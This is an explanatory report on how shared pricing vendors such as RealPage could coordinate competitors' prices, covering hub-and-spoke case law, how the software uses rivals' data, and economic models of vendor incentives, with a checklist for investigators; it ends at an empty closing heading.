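# Shared pricing vendors and coordination among competitors: how it works and how to test for it

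## How competitors come to share a pricing vendor

A third-party pricing algorithm is software from an outside vendor that recommends or sets prices for firms, some of which may compete with one another. Landlords use such software for rents, hotels for room rates and petrol stations for pump prices. The vendors often collect data from their clients that rivals could not ordinarily see, such as signed rents, renewal offers or expected occupancy. In recent years customers and governments, mostly in the United States, have sued, alleging that competitors who share a vendor charge more than they would if each priced alone. The best-known cases concern RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, and Cendyn, which sells pricing software to casino hotels.

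### What the vendor sells

Pricing vendors work in much the same way across industries, according to Harrington (2026) in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*. A firm signs a contract, pays a fee and connects its records to the vendor's system. During model training, the vendor combines those records with other clients' records and any other data it has gathered, and uses them to build a model that predicts demand or supply. During runtime operation, the vendor feeds current data into the model, which returns a price for one property or product. The firm then accepts or overrides that price.

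A rival's data can enter at either stage, with different effects. Last year's rents from the building across the road might help the model estimate how many tenants leave when rents rise by 3%. That building's vacancies this morning, fed in at runtime, could directly change today's recommendation.

A firm would have good reasons to buy this service even if none of its competitors did. The vendor has data from many clients and markets, can afford a staff of data scientists, and has more reason than any single client to invest in a good algorithm because it can license it to many firms. The firm gets better pricing for less than it would cost to build the software itself. Harrington disagrees with some plaintiffs' claim that no firm would give confidential records to a vendor that also serves its rivals unless it knew the rivals were doing the same. His reasoning, which seems right, is that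 a hotel whose software follows demand better than its staff can will earn more even if it is the only subscriber in town. The gain may shrink when competitors subscribe too, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

When competitors use the same pricing vendor, they may no longer be setting prices independently, as competition requires. The vendor and its clients may have agreed to fix prices, or only to exchange information, with higher prices as the result. The vendor may also push prices up without any client asking for this or knowing about it.

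In a 2019 study, which the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) summarises, the French and German competition authorities distinguished cases by what the vendor's clients share. Clients may share code, so that the same method produces similar reactions to the same events, or data, when the algorithm draws on a common pool or passes information between competitors. They may also share both. The authorities thought that training on competitors' data could be a concern even where the software calculates each client's price individually.

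### Hub, spokes and rim

Lawyers describe these arrangements as a wheel. The hub is the common vendor, the spokes are the competitors that deal with it, and the rim is the agreement among those competitors that turns separate contracts into one conspiracy. Without a rim, there may be several similar contracts, or even several separate conspiracies, but no single conspiracy joining everyone. The US Supreme Court reached that conclusion in *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a loan fraud case cited in the US Department of Justice's *Hub-and-Spoke Arrangements* (2019).

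A British toy case had all the elements of a hub-and-spoke arrangement but no pricing software. In the late 1990s Hasbro, the UK's leading toy manufacturer, knew that retailers were unhappy with their thin margins on its products and might stop stocking some of them. The Office of Fair Trading's *Agreements between Hasbro U.K. Ltd, Argos Ltd and Littlewoods Ltd* (2003) describes how Hasbro's managers set out to persuade shops to charge its recommended retail prices. Argos and Littlewoods mattered most because other shops followed their prices. Both sold from printed catalogues and had to set prices months ahead, so neither wanted to commit without some assurance about the other, which Hasbro provided. A Littlewoods director said he would go along, but would do some serious price cutting in the next catalogue if Argos went back on the deal. Hasbro then obtained Argos's agreement and reported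 it to Littlewoods.

In their last catalogues before the Hasbro pricing scheme, Argos and Littlewoods both sold 12 toys from Hasbro's Action Man range and priced none of them the same. In the next catalogues, their prices matched on all but one. When Argos decided to sell an electronic Pikachu at £23.75 instead of the recommended £23.99, a Hasbro manager telephoned Littlewoods, and both catalogues listed it at £23.75, a price the two were unlikely to have chosen independently. The Office of Fair Trading had no evidence that the retailers ever spoke directly. It found that they were linked because each had made joining conditional on an understanding, conveyed through Hasbro, that the other would join too. The Competition Appeal Tribunal upheld the finding.

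### Why a data company could be a stronger hub

Hasbro's scheme required many phone calls. A cartel has to agree on prices, detect members who deviate from them and punish those members. Harrington argues that a pricing vendor is better equipped for these tasks than a supplier of goods.

The pricing vendor's first advantage is that its algorithm can change recommendations as demand changes and set different prices for narrow groups of customers. This makes collusion more profitable than it would be with a less flexible recommended retail price. The second advantage is that the vendor can monitor compliance. Hasbro found out about discounting when its staff checked the shops or when Argos complained, whereas a pricing vendor receives its clients' actual prices in the normal course of business. A client could send false figures, but this would worsen the advice it is paying for, so Harrington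 expects monitoring to be close to perfect.

Harrington's remaining reason is that the vendor can withdraw its service from a client that ignores the recommendations. This looks like a weaker distinction, because a manufacturer can also cut off supply. The threat may also not be credible. *Analyzing Economic Incentives in "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracies* (Saravia and Gilbert, 2026) questions whether it was for the American retailer Toys "R" Us, which pressed toy makers to stop supplying discount warehouse clubs. The retailer would have lost a lot of its own sales by dropping a major manufacturer. Similarly, a software vendor that expels its largest client loses that client's fees. But a client that depends on the software's forecasts would also be worse off, and in formal models this dependence lets the vendor build a larger markup into its prices before clients leave.

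Saravia and Gilbert say an investigator has to establish why the hub, here the vendor, would help competitors coordinate. Hasbro, for example, wanted shelf space. Saravia and Gilbert give two usual explanations: the firms that benefit either pressure the hub or share their gains with it. For a software company, sharing the gains seems more likely, since clients who earn more from the product will presumably pay more for it. Saravia and Gilbert distinguish the software cases because the alleged coordination is closely tied to the core service the vendor sells.

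That overlap also makes the evidence harder to interpret. A toy maker that takes a close interest in shop prices invites suspicion, but clients pay a pricing vendor to do this, and the vendor needs their price data for legitimate forecasting. A vendor could therefore have all the advantages Harrington describes and never use them to coordinate competitors.

### Agreement, tacit collusion and a tool in common

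In *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) defines collusion as a coordinated strategy that firms use to raise their joint profits, usually by monitoring one another and punishing those who deviate. Collusion is express when the firms communicate about the strategy, even through a third party, as in the Hasbro case.

In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Suppose the only two petrol stations in a town each decide separately to answer any price cut with a deeper one. Once both owners understand this, neither gains by cutting, and the price can stay high even though they have never communicated. Customers are no better off than under a cartel, but US courts have generally held that such conduct does not violate the Sherman Act, the main statute against price-fixing, which forbids agreements. Stephen Breyer,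 later a Supreme Court justice, gave a practical reason for this in a 1988 opinion that Dorner quotes, which is that a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react.

Competitors may also use the same tool independently. Two hotels may buy the same software for their own reasons and accept its recommendations because they fill rooms profitably, without considering whether the other does the same. Their prices may well move together. According to the OECD, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took the view in 2018 that using a shared algorithm does not in itself breach competition law, and that the companies must also have some intention to suppress competition.

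Whether clients of a shared vendor have made an agreement can depend on what they know. In a European case about E-Turas, an information system that several firms shared, the court held that firms aware of a pricing restriction in the system could be presumed to have taken part in it. They could rebut that presumption by publicly distancing themselves from the restriction, reporting it or producing other evidence, such as proof that they regularly gave discounts above the system's cap. If the vendor coordinates its clients without their knowledge, there may be no agreement. Japan's competition authority has suggested that the vendor itself might then be liable for monopolisation, provided it supplies the great majority of the pricing algorithms in a market.

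### What counts as a competitive price

Economists use the word "collusion" more broadly than lawyers do. Saravia and Gilbert explain that economists apply it to any outcome in which strategic interaction between firms raises the market price above a relevant competitive benchmark. For shared pricing software, the useful benchmark is the prices firms would choose independently if each had equally good information about demand, and prices above it are supracompetitive.

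Pricing software can raise rents without collusion. Suppose a landlord charges $1,500 a month all year because nobody in the office can forecast demand. Good software might recommend $1,650 in June, a 10% increase, and $1,400 in January. If the landlord next door buys the same product, the two buildings' rents will rise and fall together, also without collusion.

The better way to measure harm is to compare the June rent after the purchase with what the two landlords would charge that month if each had its own equally good forecaster and gave no weight to the other's profit. If they would still charge $1,650, competition is intact. If they would charge $1,600, then $50 of the rent is supracompetitive. Comparing June rents before and after the purchase would count the whole $150 increase as harm. Nobody observes the market with separate forecasters, so an investigator has to estimate its rents,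 and much of the disagreement in real cases is about how to do that.

High prices alone are weak evidence of coordination, since a housing shortage or rising costs will also produce them. Parallel prices are not much better, because petrol stations that buy from the same wholesale market, for example, all raise their prices when wholesale fuel gets more expensive. The matching catalogue prices in the Hasbro case were persuasive because they appeared suddenly, included an odd figure like £23.75, and came with emails in which Hasbro staff told one retailer what the other intended to do.

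### Where the question has arisen

US plaintiffs have brought claims over apartment rents (against RealPage and its competitor Yardi), hotel rooms (Cendyn and IDeaS), equipment rental and out-of-network health care. Harrington reported that, as of January 2026, the apartment cases had survived early motions to dismiss while the hotel cases were going badly. Nobody had yet brought a case over petrol, though authorities in Brazil and Canada were investigating.

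In June 2026, California drivers filed a lawsuit accusing gas station operators, including Marathon and Circle K, of colluding through Kalibrate's pricing software, according to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026). The complaint describes a "restoration" tool that helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices at the same time. By then, the US Department of Justice had settled its own suits against RealPage and Agri Stats, a data company that serves meat processors.

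Other cases concern the exchange of information, and the intermediary need not recommend a price. Examples include Agri Stats and the investigation that the CMA opened in March 2026 into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the hotel data tool STR. In November 2026 two ticket buyers sued the major US airlines over a data hub run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, as reported in Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*.

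### The questions an investigator must answer

The order matters, because an early answer can end the inquiry or change what a later one means.

1. Do the vendor's clients compete with one another, and what share of the competitors in the market use its algorithm? That share is the adoption rate.
2. Which nonpublic data does each client hand over, and can it affect a rival's price through model training, through runtime operation, or not at all?
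3. How could this particular arrangement raise prices, and what pattern would it leave that better forecasting would not?
4. Are prices above the competitive benchmark? Do they rise with the adoption rate, and do firms price as if their rivals' profits mattered to them?
5. What does the algorithm recommend when someone changes its inputs one at a time?
6. Did the competitors agree to anything? They might have agreed to hire the vendor, to follow its recommendations or to exchange data, and each of these needs its own evidence.
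7. If they did not agree on prices, does the law still forbid the exchange of data or the software itself?
8. What change would stop the harm and leave the legitimate forecasting in place, and how could an outsider check that the vendor has made it?

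## Tracing what the software takes in and what it recommends

To find out whether one landlord's data can change another's rent, an investigator has to follow the data through the vendor's system, from the leasing office's records to the price a tenant sees. RealPage is a good example because *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) gives a detailed account of how its software worked. This is an amended complaint that the Department of Justice and ten states brought against RealPage and six property management companies: Greystar, Camden, Cortland, LivCor, Willow Bridge and Cushman & Wakefield. The complaint quotes internal documents and testimony, but it contains one side's allegations. The news organisation ProPublica reported that RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The rest of this section describes the system before that settlement.

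RealPage sold three pricing products. YieldStar was its main older system, and AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which followed in 2020, shared much of YieldStar's code. Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage acquired from Rainmaker in 2017, worked differently.

### What RealPage collected

Every night, RealPage gathered lease records from AIRM and YieldStar clients. These covered the rent after discounts, the length and status of each lease, the apartment's layout and amenities, and how many people had visited or applied. The biggest difference from what anyone could find online was the data on renewals, since listings sites show the asking rent for empty apartments but not the rent tenants agree to when they renew.

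The data pool extended well beyond the landlords who bought pricing software. RealPage also drew on clients of OneSite, its property management program, and of two analytics products. The government says agreements with these clients gave RealPage data on more than 16 million units, while AIRM and YieldStar priced about 3 million. RealPage (2021) likewise advertised that AIRM used lease transactions from over 13 million units. A landlord who set rents by hand could therefore still supply data that helped price a competitor's units.

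Clients seem to have understood the exchange of data. A revenue management director at Greystar testified that she knew competing landlords' data went into a single pool with Greystar's. One potential client told RealPage that using other subscribers' data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing".

### Following one apartment's price

Suppose a two-bedroom apartment becomes vacant in a building that uses AIRM. According to the complaint, rivals' nonpublic data could affect its rent when the model was trained, when the software priced the floor plan, and when it priced the individual unit.

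AIRM's models were trained three or four times a year on millions of leases and applications from around the country. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement to the court, describes three models. One predicted how likely prospective tenants were to apply for a unit. The other two predicted how likely current tenants were to renew, one before the landlord had approved a renewal offer and one after. Training produced numerical weights, like the coefficients in a regression, which AIRM then applied to clients' properties nationwide. The government makes this allegation about training only against AIRM, but it alleges that both AIRM and YieldStar used rivals' data at runtime.

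At runtime, the software priced each floor plan (a group of units with a similar layout). RealPage first matched the floor plan with peers that had the same number of bedrooms and similar rents, starting within half a mile and searching farther if necessary. From the peers' signed leases, the software calculated a market range with a smoothed minimum and maximum. It also forecast vacancies and applications at the client's own building, and recommended a new price if leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast.

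Even if leasing was on track, the software could recommend a different rent because the peers' rents had changed. Say our two-bedroom floor plan rents for $1,900 and the peers' range is $1,700 to $2,200, which puts it 40% of the way up. If the range shifts to $1,750 to $2,250, staying at 40% raises the rent to $1,950, although nothing has changed inside the building.

The software calculated how far to move a price by estimating how many leases the floor plan would gain or lose at each rent. Peers' leases went into this estimate too. RealPage told one client in training that the result might be a $50 increase instead of a $10 one.

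The property manager then set the floor plan's price, and the software turned it into a price for each unit, move-in date and lease length. It adjusted for features such as a good view, for how long the unit had been empty and for how many leases would end at the same time. If many apartments were due to become vacant in 12 months, a 12-month lease would cost more than an 11-month one. A setting named "market seasonality" added competitors' expiring leases to this calculation. One of the largest US landlords used it at 98% of its properties. The adjustment for expiring leases could only raise a price, and it applied even if the manager had rejected the floor plan recommendation, so an investigator who looked only at accepted recommendations would miss it.

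RealPage described the system differently in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022). It said its software had no visibility into availability at other properties. It also said that a building's own supply and demand determined whether the price should change, and that aggregated, anonymised rents from elsewhere only helped determine by how much. This is hard to reconcile with the government's account of market seasonality. The code and its logs should settle the matter by showing whether competitors' expiring leases enter the calculation. Aggregation is a weaker defence, because a landlord who never sees a rival's rent can still receive a price that depends on it.

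RealPage made a better argument about signed rents in September 2024. It pointed out that they are lower on average than advertised rents, because landlords give discounts, so banning nonpublic data might not help renters. This is plausible for the market range, which would probably be higher if the software calculated it from advertised rents. The argument does not apply to the concern about rivals' future vacancies.

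### LRO and data that the landlord enters

LRO clients entered competitors' rents themselves each week. LRO's main developer, Donald Davidoff, said he had relied on public market data to head off concerns about collusion. In a 2018 training deck, RealPage told clients that it could not update competitors' rents for them, even if those competitors also used LRO, because that could be illegal price collusion. The government argues that AIRM and YieldStar did what RealPage had said it could not do for LRO clients.

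Manually entered data may not be public. A manager can copy a rent from a website or telephone a nearby competitor for it, and LRO accepts either figure. A few clients also subscribed to AutoComp, which supplied competitors' rents, visitor traffic and occupancy from RealPage's telephone surveys.

In a private lawsuit, renters alleged that by 2020 RealPage had combined data from LRO and YieldStar in one database. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee let the claim proceed in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2023), but noted that discovery might show LRO still used only public data. A shared database would not prove that LRO used nonpublic data, because two products can use different parts of the same database. The renters also cited a contract in which the landlord AvalonBay let the vendor use only AvalonBay's own data and public data to price its apartments. If the vendor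 complied, it could run LRO without pooled data.

For each item of data, an investigator should ask whether it is public, how old it is, how local it is and when it enters the system. Recent, local data used at runtime is the most worrying. The map below follows the government's account.

| Data item | Public? | Age | How local | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed rents | No | Nightly updates, with two to three years of history | National for training; nearby peers for pricing | AIRM training; AIRM and YieldStar runtime |
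| Renewal offers and acceptances | No | Nightly updates | National for training; local for pricing | AIRM training; AIRM and YieldStar runtime |
| Visits and applications | No | Nightly updates | National for training; own or similar property for forecasts | AIRM training; AIRM and YieldStar runtime |
| Competitors' expiring leases | No | Forward-looking | Zip code, neighbourhood or submarket | AIRM and YieldStar runtime, for unit prices |
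| RealPage's telephone surveys | Mostly not | Monthly calls | Individual floor plans | Runtime, including LRO with AutoComp |
| Rents the landlord enters | Depends on how the landlord got them | Weekly | Competitors the landlord follows | LRO runtime |

### Rules that limited price cuts

AIRM and YieldStar also had what RealPage called guardrails, which could override the model's normal result. The best known, the hard floor, stopped the software from recommending a rent below the peers' smoothed minimum. In the example above, the software would not recommend less than $1,700, however many two-bedrooms were empty. The maximum was a soft ceiling, which recommendations could exceed.

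"Revenue protection" reduced the number of leases the software aimed for. Suppose a landlord wants to fill ten apartments, but only seven are forecast to rent at or above the price floor. The software would look for the rent that earned the most from seven leases instead of cutting the price to fill all ten. In June 2023, a landlord with many empty units complained that the model must be broken because rents were not falling. RealPage explained that leasing fewer units at higher prices could still bring in more revenue.

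RealPage (2024) responded to such criticism that its software never recommends withholding vacant units, and that its clients' vacancy rates are consistently below the national average. The claim about withholding could be true even if the government is right about revenue protection, since the three remaining apartments would still be on the market, but at a rent few people would pay. The vacancy comparison does not show how full the same buildings would have been with lower rents. RealPage also said in 2022 that it recommended increases only when demand exceeded supply. Investigators could test that directly with logs from periods when revenue protection was active.

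RealPage's "sold-out mode" applied when a floor plan reached its target occupancy, even if some units were still available. An earlier version recommended 95% of the floor plan's own highest recent rent. In 2022, RealPage changed the rule to recommend the highest rent among the floor plan's peers. The change is useful evidence because both versions did the same job, but only the newer one needed competitors' rents.

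Another rule, the "governor", treated increases and decreases differently. If the model calculated that today's best price would bring in more revenue than yesterday's, the software recommended it. If it would bring in less, the software recommended the recent average instead. RealPage replies that its recommendations go up, down or stay the same, which can be true even if a system raises prices more readily than it lowers them.

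Some of these features could raise rents without linking competitors. The governor's bias would exist even if RealPage had only one client in a city. In one case, RealPage matched a property with peers more than 100 miles away, although suitable ones existed within five miles. RealPage explained that without the distant peers, the property would be at the top of its market and AIRM would have less room to recommend increases. Buildings that far apart do not compete for tenants, so this looks like a way to raise one client's rent rather than to coordinate it with a rival's.

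Surrogate data is a more direct link. When a building had less than two years of history, or too few units of one type, RealPage borrowed records from a similar property. One of the largest landlords used surrogates at over 80% of its properties. Two competitors with the same surrogates would have similar estimates of demand, and so receive similar prices, even if neither's data reached the other. A new building needs some substitute for its missing history, but the data could come from a city where the building does not compete.

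### How often landlords followed the recommendations

A property manager could accept all the day's recommendations at once. To reject one, or to keep yesterday's rent, the manager had to handle it individually and write a business reason. The reason usually went to a RealPage pricing adviser, though some landlords used their own revenue managers, whom RealPage had certified. If the adviser disagreed, the disagreement went to the property manager's superior.

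Auto-accept accepted price changes within set limits, by default 3% a day and 8% a week, so clients no longer had to decide on them each day. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to turn the feature on with limits of 0%. At that setting it would accept no changes, but advisers would then only have to discuss widening the limits.

RealPage says its customers set their own rents, can reject any recommendation and are never punished for doing so. The government argues that rejecting a recommendation took more work and brought in a supervisor, which can be true without any punishment. RealPage also says it warns clients against agreeing with the model 100% of the time, but internal AIRM training described building enough trust for clients to accept every recommendation.

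Acceptance rates depend heavily on how acceptance is defined. The Department of Justice puts average acceptance for new leases at 40–50% between January 2017 and June 2023, counting only final prices within 1% of the recommendation. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5%, and more than 85% were within 5%. In its 2022 document, RealPage said clients would commonly follow 80–95% of recommendations, but in 2024 it said acceptance was far lower than critics had alleged.

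The 85% figure can overstate how closely managers follow the software, because rents do not usually change much overnight. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000, the software recommends $2,060 and the manager keeps the rent at $2,000. The final price is within 3% of the recommendation even though the manager ignored it. A better measure would be how far managers moved from yesterday's price towards the recommended one.

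### Advisers, meetings and telephone calls

Competitors could also learn about one another through a shared adviser. In at least 683 zip codes, the same RealPage adviser was responsible for properties that different landlords managed. An investigator would need the advisers' messages to establish whether they passed information between clients.

RealPage also held monthly user meetings, which it said were for product feedback and wider industry issues and were neither designed nor used for discussing rents. The chat from a May 2021 meeting contradicts this. Over about 15 minutes, representatives of 15 landlords described their plans for renewal increases and discounts. Many said they were raising rents or offering fewer discounts, and someone from Willow Bridge asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" LivCor's representative testified that similar discussions took place many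 times between early 2020 and mid-2022. RealPage added an antitrust warning to its presentations in late 2022, after press coverage of the software.

RealPage also collected data through telephone surveys, making more than 50,000 calls a month to ask properties about occupancy, rents and concessions, such as a free month. Landlords also called one another. In September 2020, Camden's director of revenue management asked several competitors how much they were raising rents on renewals, and Camden then raised its own cap on increases to match LivCor's gains. A year later, a Cortland manager got rents from two competitors to help decide how to respond to YieldStar's recommendations.

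These contacts complicate the case against the software, because rents might have moved together without it. RealPage argues that landlords who price by hand routinely survey competitors, and that its software reduces the risk of collusion by relying more on a building's own data. That argument would be more convincing if the software had replaced the calls, but the government alleges that many landlords used the software and still called competitors.

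### How much of the market the software covered

In the local submarkets the government lists, AIRM and YieldStar priced about 26% to 69% of conventional apartments, a category that excludes student, senior, military and income-restricted housing. RealPage says the two products price less than 7% of units nationally, and LRO less than 4%, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive.

Both sets of figures could be right. The government's estimate of 3 million units is about 21% of the 14 million conventional apartments that RealPage counted in 2023. A share below 7% requires a total of more than about 43 million units, which must include rented houses and small buildings. A national average is also a poor guide to a neighbourhood where most large buildings use the software. But the government chose markets with high coverage, so its range does not describe a typical market.

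Adding properties that used OneSite raises the government's range to between 30% and 78%. According to Multifamily Dive, RealPage's lawyer objected that OneSite does not recommend rents and that many of its users do not buy RealPage's pricing software. The Department of Justice replied in *Plaintiffs' Response in Opposition to Defendant RealPage's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that OneSite is one of the ways landlords share data for pricing. RealPage is right that OneSite users should not count toward the adoption rate, but an investigator should include them when separately reporting how much of the market the software can draw data from.

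### What to request

Every request should ask for dated versions, because the software changed. In September 2025 RealPage said it had already stopped using unaffiliated properties' nonpublic data to calculate recommendations for any customer. It also said the Department of Justice had reviewed its pricing software in 2017 without objecting, but that was before AIRM existed and sold-out mode used competitors' highest rents.

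| What to request | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| Contracts, including exceptions for particular clients | Whether clients agreed to pool data, and whether the vendor can work without pooling |
| A list of all inputs, with source, age and location | Which inputs rivals could not ordinarily see |
| Training datasets and retraining dates | Whether the model learned from old, broad data or from competitors' recent local leases |
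| Runtime logs with each intermediate calculation | Whether a rival's data changed a particular price, and at which step |
| Peer and surrogate lists, with reasons for changes | Whether the system linked direct competitors, and whether staff chose peers to allow higher rents |
| Past versions of the code and design notes | When each rule began, and whether an earlier version worked without rivals' data |
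| Yesterday's price, the recommendation and the final price | How much recommendations actually influenced managers |
| Override requests, adviser messages and auto-accept settings | Who really set prices, and whether advisers passed information between clients |
| Meeting chats, emails and survey notes | Whether competitors shared plans outside the software |
| Units priced, units supplying data and total units in each local market | The adoption rate, and separately the share of the market that supplied data |

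## How a shared vendor could raise prices, and what each way predicts

Even if the logs show that a rival's leases changed a building's recommended rent, tenants may have paid no more than they would have under competition. If they did pay more, the cause could be any of the three Harrington distinguishes: a price-fixing agreement, an agreement to exchange information, or a vendor acting on its own.

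The vendor's aim affects the prices it recommends. A vendor running a cartel wants to maximize its clients' combined profits, while one working for itself wants large fees, which depend on how much better off a client is with the software than without it.

### A vendor working for itself

Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, built a model to test whether a vendor would raise prices without being asked, and found that the argument for expecting this fails. The argument is that when two competitors license the same algorithm, the algorithm competes against itself, and if both competitors earned more from higher prices, the vendor could charge both a higher fee.

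In one model, many small hotels each sell in many market segments, such as one type of room on one night. In each segment a hotel sells a − b·p + d·P rooms, where a is the strength of demand, p is the hotel's own price and P is the average price of its rivals. A hotel loses b customers for every dollar it adds to its own price and gains d customers for every dollar its rivals add to theirs. Only the vendor can see a, so a hotel without the software has to charge the same price in every segment. The vendor announces a pricing rule and a fee, and each hotel decides whether to subscribe.

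Let b = 2 and d = 1, let costs be zero, and let a be 80 in half the segments and 120 in the other half. A hotel that can see demand chooses p to maximise p(a − 2p + P), which gives p = (a + P)/4. Since all the hotels are alike, P equals p, and the price is a/3. The competitive benchmark is therefore $26.70 when demand is weak and $40 when it is strong. Hotels that cannot see demand charge a third of the average a, or $33.30. The table compares these prices with those that two vendors recommend, assuming every hotel subscribes and charges the recommended price.

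| Who sets prices | Weak demand | Strong demand | Average price | Profit per hotel, before fees | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels that cannot see demand | $33.30 | $33.30 | $33.30 | 2,222 | 2,422 |
| Competitors that each see demand | $26.70 | $40.00 | $33.30 | 2,311 | 2,311 |
| A vendor maximising its fees | $23.30 | $43.30 | $33.30 | 2,322 | 2,272 |
| A vendor maximising its clients' joint profit | $40.00 | $60.00 | $50.00 | 2,600 | 1,300 |

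Profit and consumer surplus are averages per segment. Consumer surplus is the difference between what guests were willing to pay and what they paid.

The fee-maximising vendor leaves the average price exactly where competition would put it. To see why, write its rule as an average price m plus γ dollars for every unit by which demand exceeds its average. Call the average of a μ (here 100) and its variance σ² (here 400). With zero costs and full adoption:

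Subscriber's profit = m(μ − (b − d)m) + γ(1 − (b − d)γ)σ²

Profit of a hotel that leaves = (μ + dm)² / 4b

Highest possible fee = γ(1 − (b − d)γ)σ² − (μ − (2b − d)m)² / 4b

The fee is the first line minus the second, because no hotel will pay more than the software is worth to it. The average price m appears only in the last term of the fee. That term is a square, so it can only reduce the fee, and the vendor does best by making it zero, which it does by setting m to the competitive average, μ/(2b − d) = $33.30.

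If the vendor adds $5 to both prices, each subscriber earns about 142 more. But a hotel that left would earn about 170 more than it would have by leaving before the increase, because its rivals would still charge the higher prices and it could choose its own price in response. Subscribing is therefore worth less relative to leaving, and the highest fee the vendor can charge falls from 100 to about 72. The option to leave constrains the vendor even though every hotel subscribes.

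At $40 and $60, the prices that maximise joint profit, the vendor would have to pay hotels to subscribe, because a subscriber would earn 2,600, while a hotel that left and charged $37.50 everywhere would earn about 2,812.

### Prices that respond more to demand

The vendor is free to change γ, which is how much the price responds to demand, because hotels outside the system cannot exploit the change. They cannot tell strong segments from weak ones, so they care only about their rivals' average price. The fee is highest when γ is 1/(2(b − d)), which is 50 cents per unit of demand in the example. Independent competitors would choose 1/(2b − d), or 33 cents.

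The fee-maximising vendor's response to demand is larger because a hotel that raises its price when demand is strong sends some customers to its rivals, which makes it profitable for them to charge more too. An independent hotel ignores its rivals' gain, but the vendor counts it because it sells to all of them. The gap between the vendor's strong-demand and weak-demand prices is $20, the same as a cartel's, but its average price is the same as under competition.

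Guests lose a little from this, because they book more rooms when prices are high. Consumer surplus is about 2% lower than under the competitive benchmark, compared with 44% lower at the joint-profit prices. Guests lose more when hotels that could not see demand begin to see it, even if the hotels compete, since consumer surplus then falls from 2,422 to 2,311. This is another reason to compare prices with those of equally well-informed competitors rather than with earlier prices.

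The effect is larger when the products are closer substitutes. If d is 1.5 instead of 1, competitors who see demand charge $32 and $48, and the vendor recommends $20 and $60. An earlier model by Harrington, in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, has the same result.

In the model, a vendor with only one client in town could charge it up to 50 for a rule designed for that client, so the software is worth buying even if no competitor buys it, as Harrington argues. When every hotel subscribes, the highest fee rises to 100. The benefit of subscribing therefore doubles, whereas Harrington has said it may shrink as competitors sign up. This gives both the vendor and its clients a reason to want more of the market on the system, even though the average price doesn't change.

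### Keeping clients to the recommended prices

So far the hotels have had to charge whatever the vendor recommends. If they can override it, they have a profit incentive to do so. When demand is strong and every other hotel charges the recommended $43.30, a hotel's most profitable price is about $40.80. When demand is weak and the others charge the recommended $23.30, it is about $25.80. A hotel that overrode both recommendations would earn an extra 12.5 per segment.

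In Harrington and Ortner's full model, the vendor prevents this by permanently cutting off any client that doesn't follow its recommendations. The threat doesn't work if the fee equals the software's full value to the client, because the client would then lose nothing by being cut off. So the vendor lets the client keep some of the gain and moves its recommended prices slightly towards the ones the client would choose.

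How far it has to go depends on how much the clients care about future profit. If next period's profit is worth 90% as much to them as this period's, the prices become $23.70 and $43.00 and the fee falls to just under 99, which leaves each client about 1.1. If clients care only about this period's profit, no threat works, and the best the vendor can do is recommend the competitive benchmark. The average price is $33.30 throughout.

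The threat is credible in the model because each hotel is so small that losing it costs the vendor nothing. This is hard to apply to RealPage and a landlord as large as Greystar. Clients in the model also never override a recommendation, because they all find it worthwhile to comply, whereas at RealPage fewer than half of final prices were within 1% of the recommendation. Harrington and Ortner acknowledge the mismatch and call for a theory in which clients follow some recommendations and reject others. They expect compliance to be less reliable for apartments than for petrol. Rents change slowly enough for a manager to think about each one, while a petrol station that reprices several times a day may have to let the software set its prices.

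The paper discloses that a defendant in a private lawsuit over the use of a data analytics company had retained Harrington, and that nobody connected with the litigation funded the work or had a right to review it. The finding that a vendor would not build in a markup is useful to such a defendant. But anyone can check the algebra, so the assumptions deserve more attention than the disclosure.

Linear demand allows the fee to be split into one part for the average price and another for the response to demand. With a different demand curve, the average might move. The result also requires that hotels outside the system cannot see demand at all. If they had their own software, they could exploit a steep pricing rule, and the vendor might have to flatten it. The flat fee matters too, because a vendor paid a percentage of its clients' revenue would have a more direct interest in high prices.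 Harrington and Ortner do not study that case. There must also be a single vendor that understands what its algorithm does, which excludes software that reaches high prices by trial and error. The assumption that firms are tiny seems less important for the average price than for the threat of expulsion. Harrington got the same pricing rule with just two firms committed to the software, as long as demand varied enough.

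### A vendor organising a cartel

If the vendor and its clients have an agreement, the vendor tries to raise the clients' joint profit, even though a higher price reduces its fee. It still has to keep them in the scheme, since in the example each member of a cartel charging $40 and $60 would do better by leaving.

Harrington's *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion With a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm* explains what can keep firms with a shared vendor. A firm that leaves can undercut its rivals, but it loses the software's ability to adjust prices to demand. The more useful the software is, the more a firm loses by leaving, so the vendor can recommend a larger markup before any firm leaves.

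In the hotel example, suppose the vendor charges no fee and subscribers must use its prices. The vendor can then raise the average price about $9.40 above the competitive level before a hotel would rather leave, which gives prices of about $32.80 and $52.80. If demand varies more, between 70 and 130, the competitive average is unchanged but the software is worth more than twice as much to a hotel, so the largest markup the vendor can sustain rises to about $14.10.

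This result depends on clients having to use the vendor's prices once they sign up. If a client could keep the software but ignore its recommendations, it would get the forecast without charging the markup, and the vendor would need to detect and punish this. Harrington points out elsewhere that a vendor that receives its clients' actual prices is well placed to do so.

Evidence that the vendor's algorithm forecasts well cannot settle whether there is an agreement. Useful software gives clients an innocent reason to subscribe, but it also makes collusion more profitable. Harrington notes that a vendor with nothing useful to offer would be suspicious from the start, because coordination would be the only service it had left to sell.

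### Why a cartel's vendor might hide what it knows

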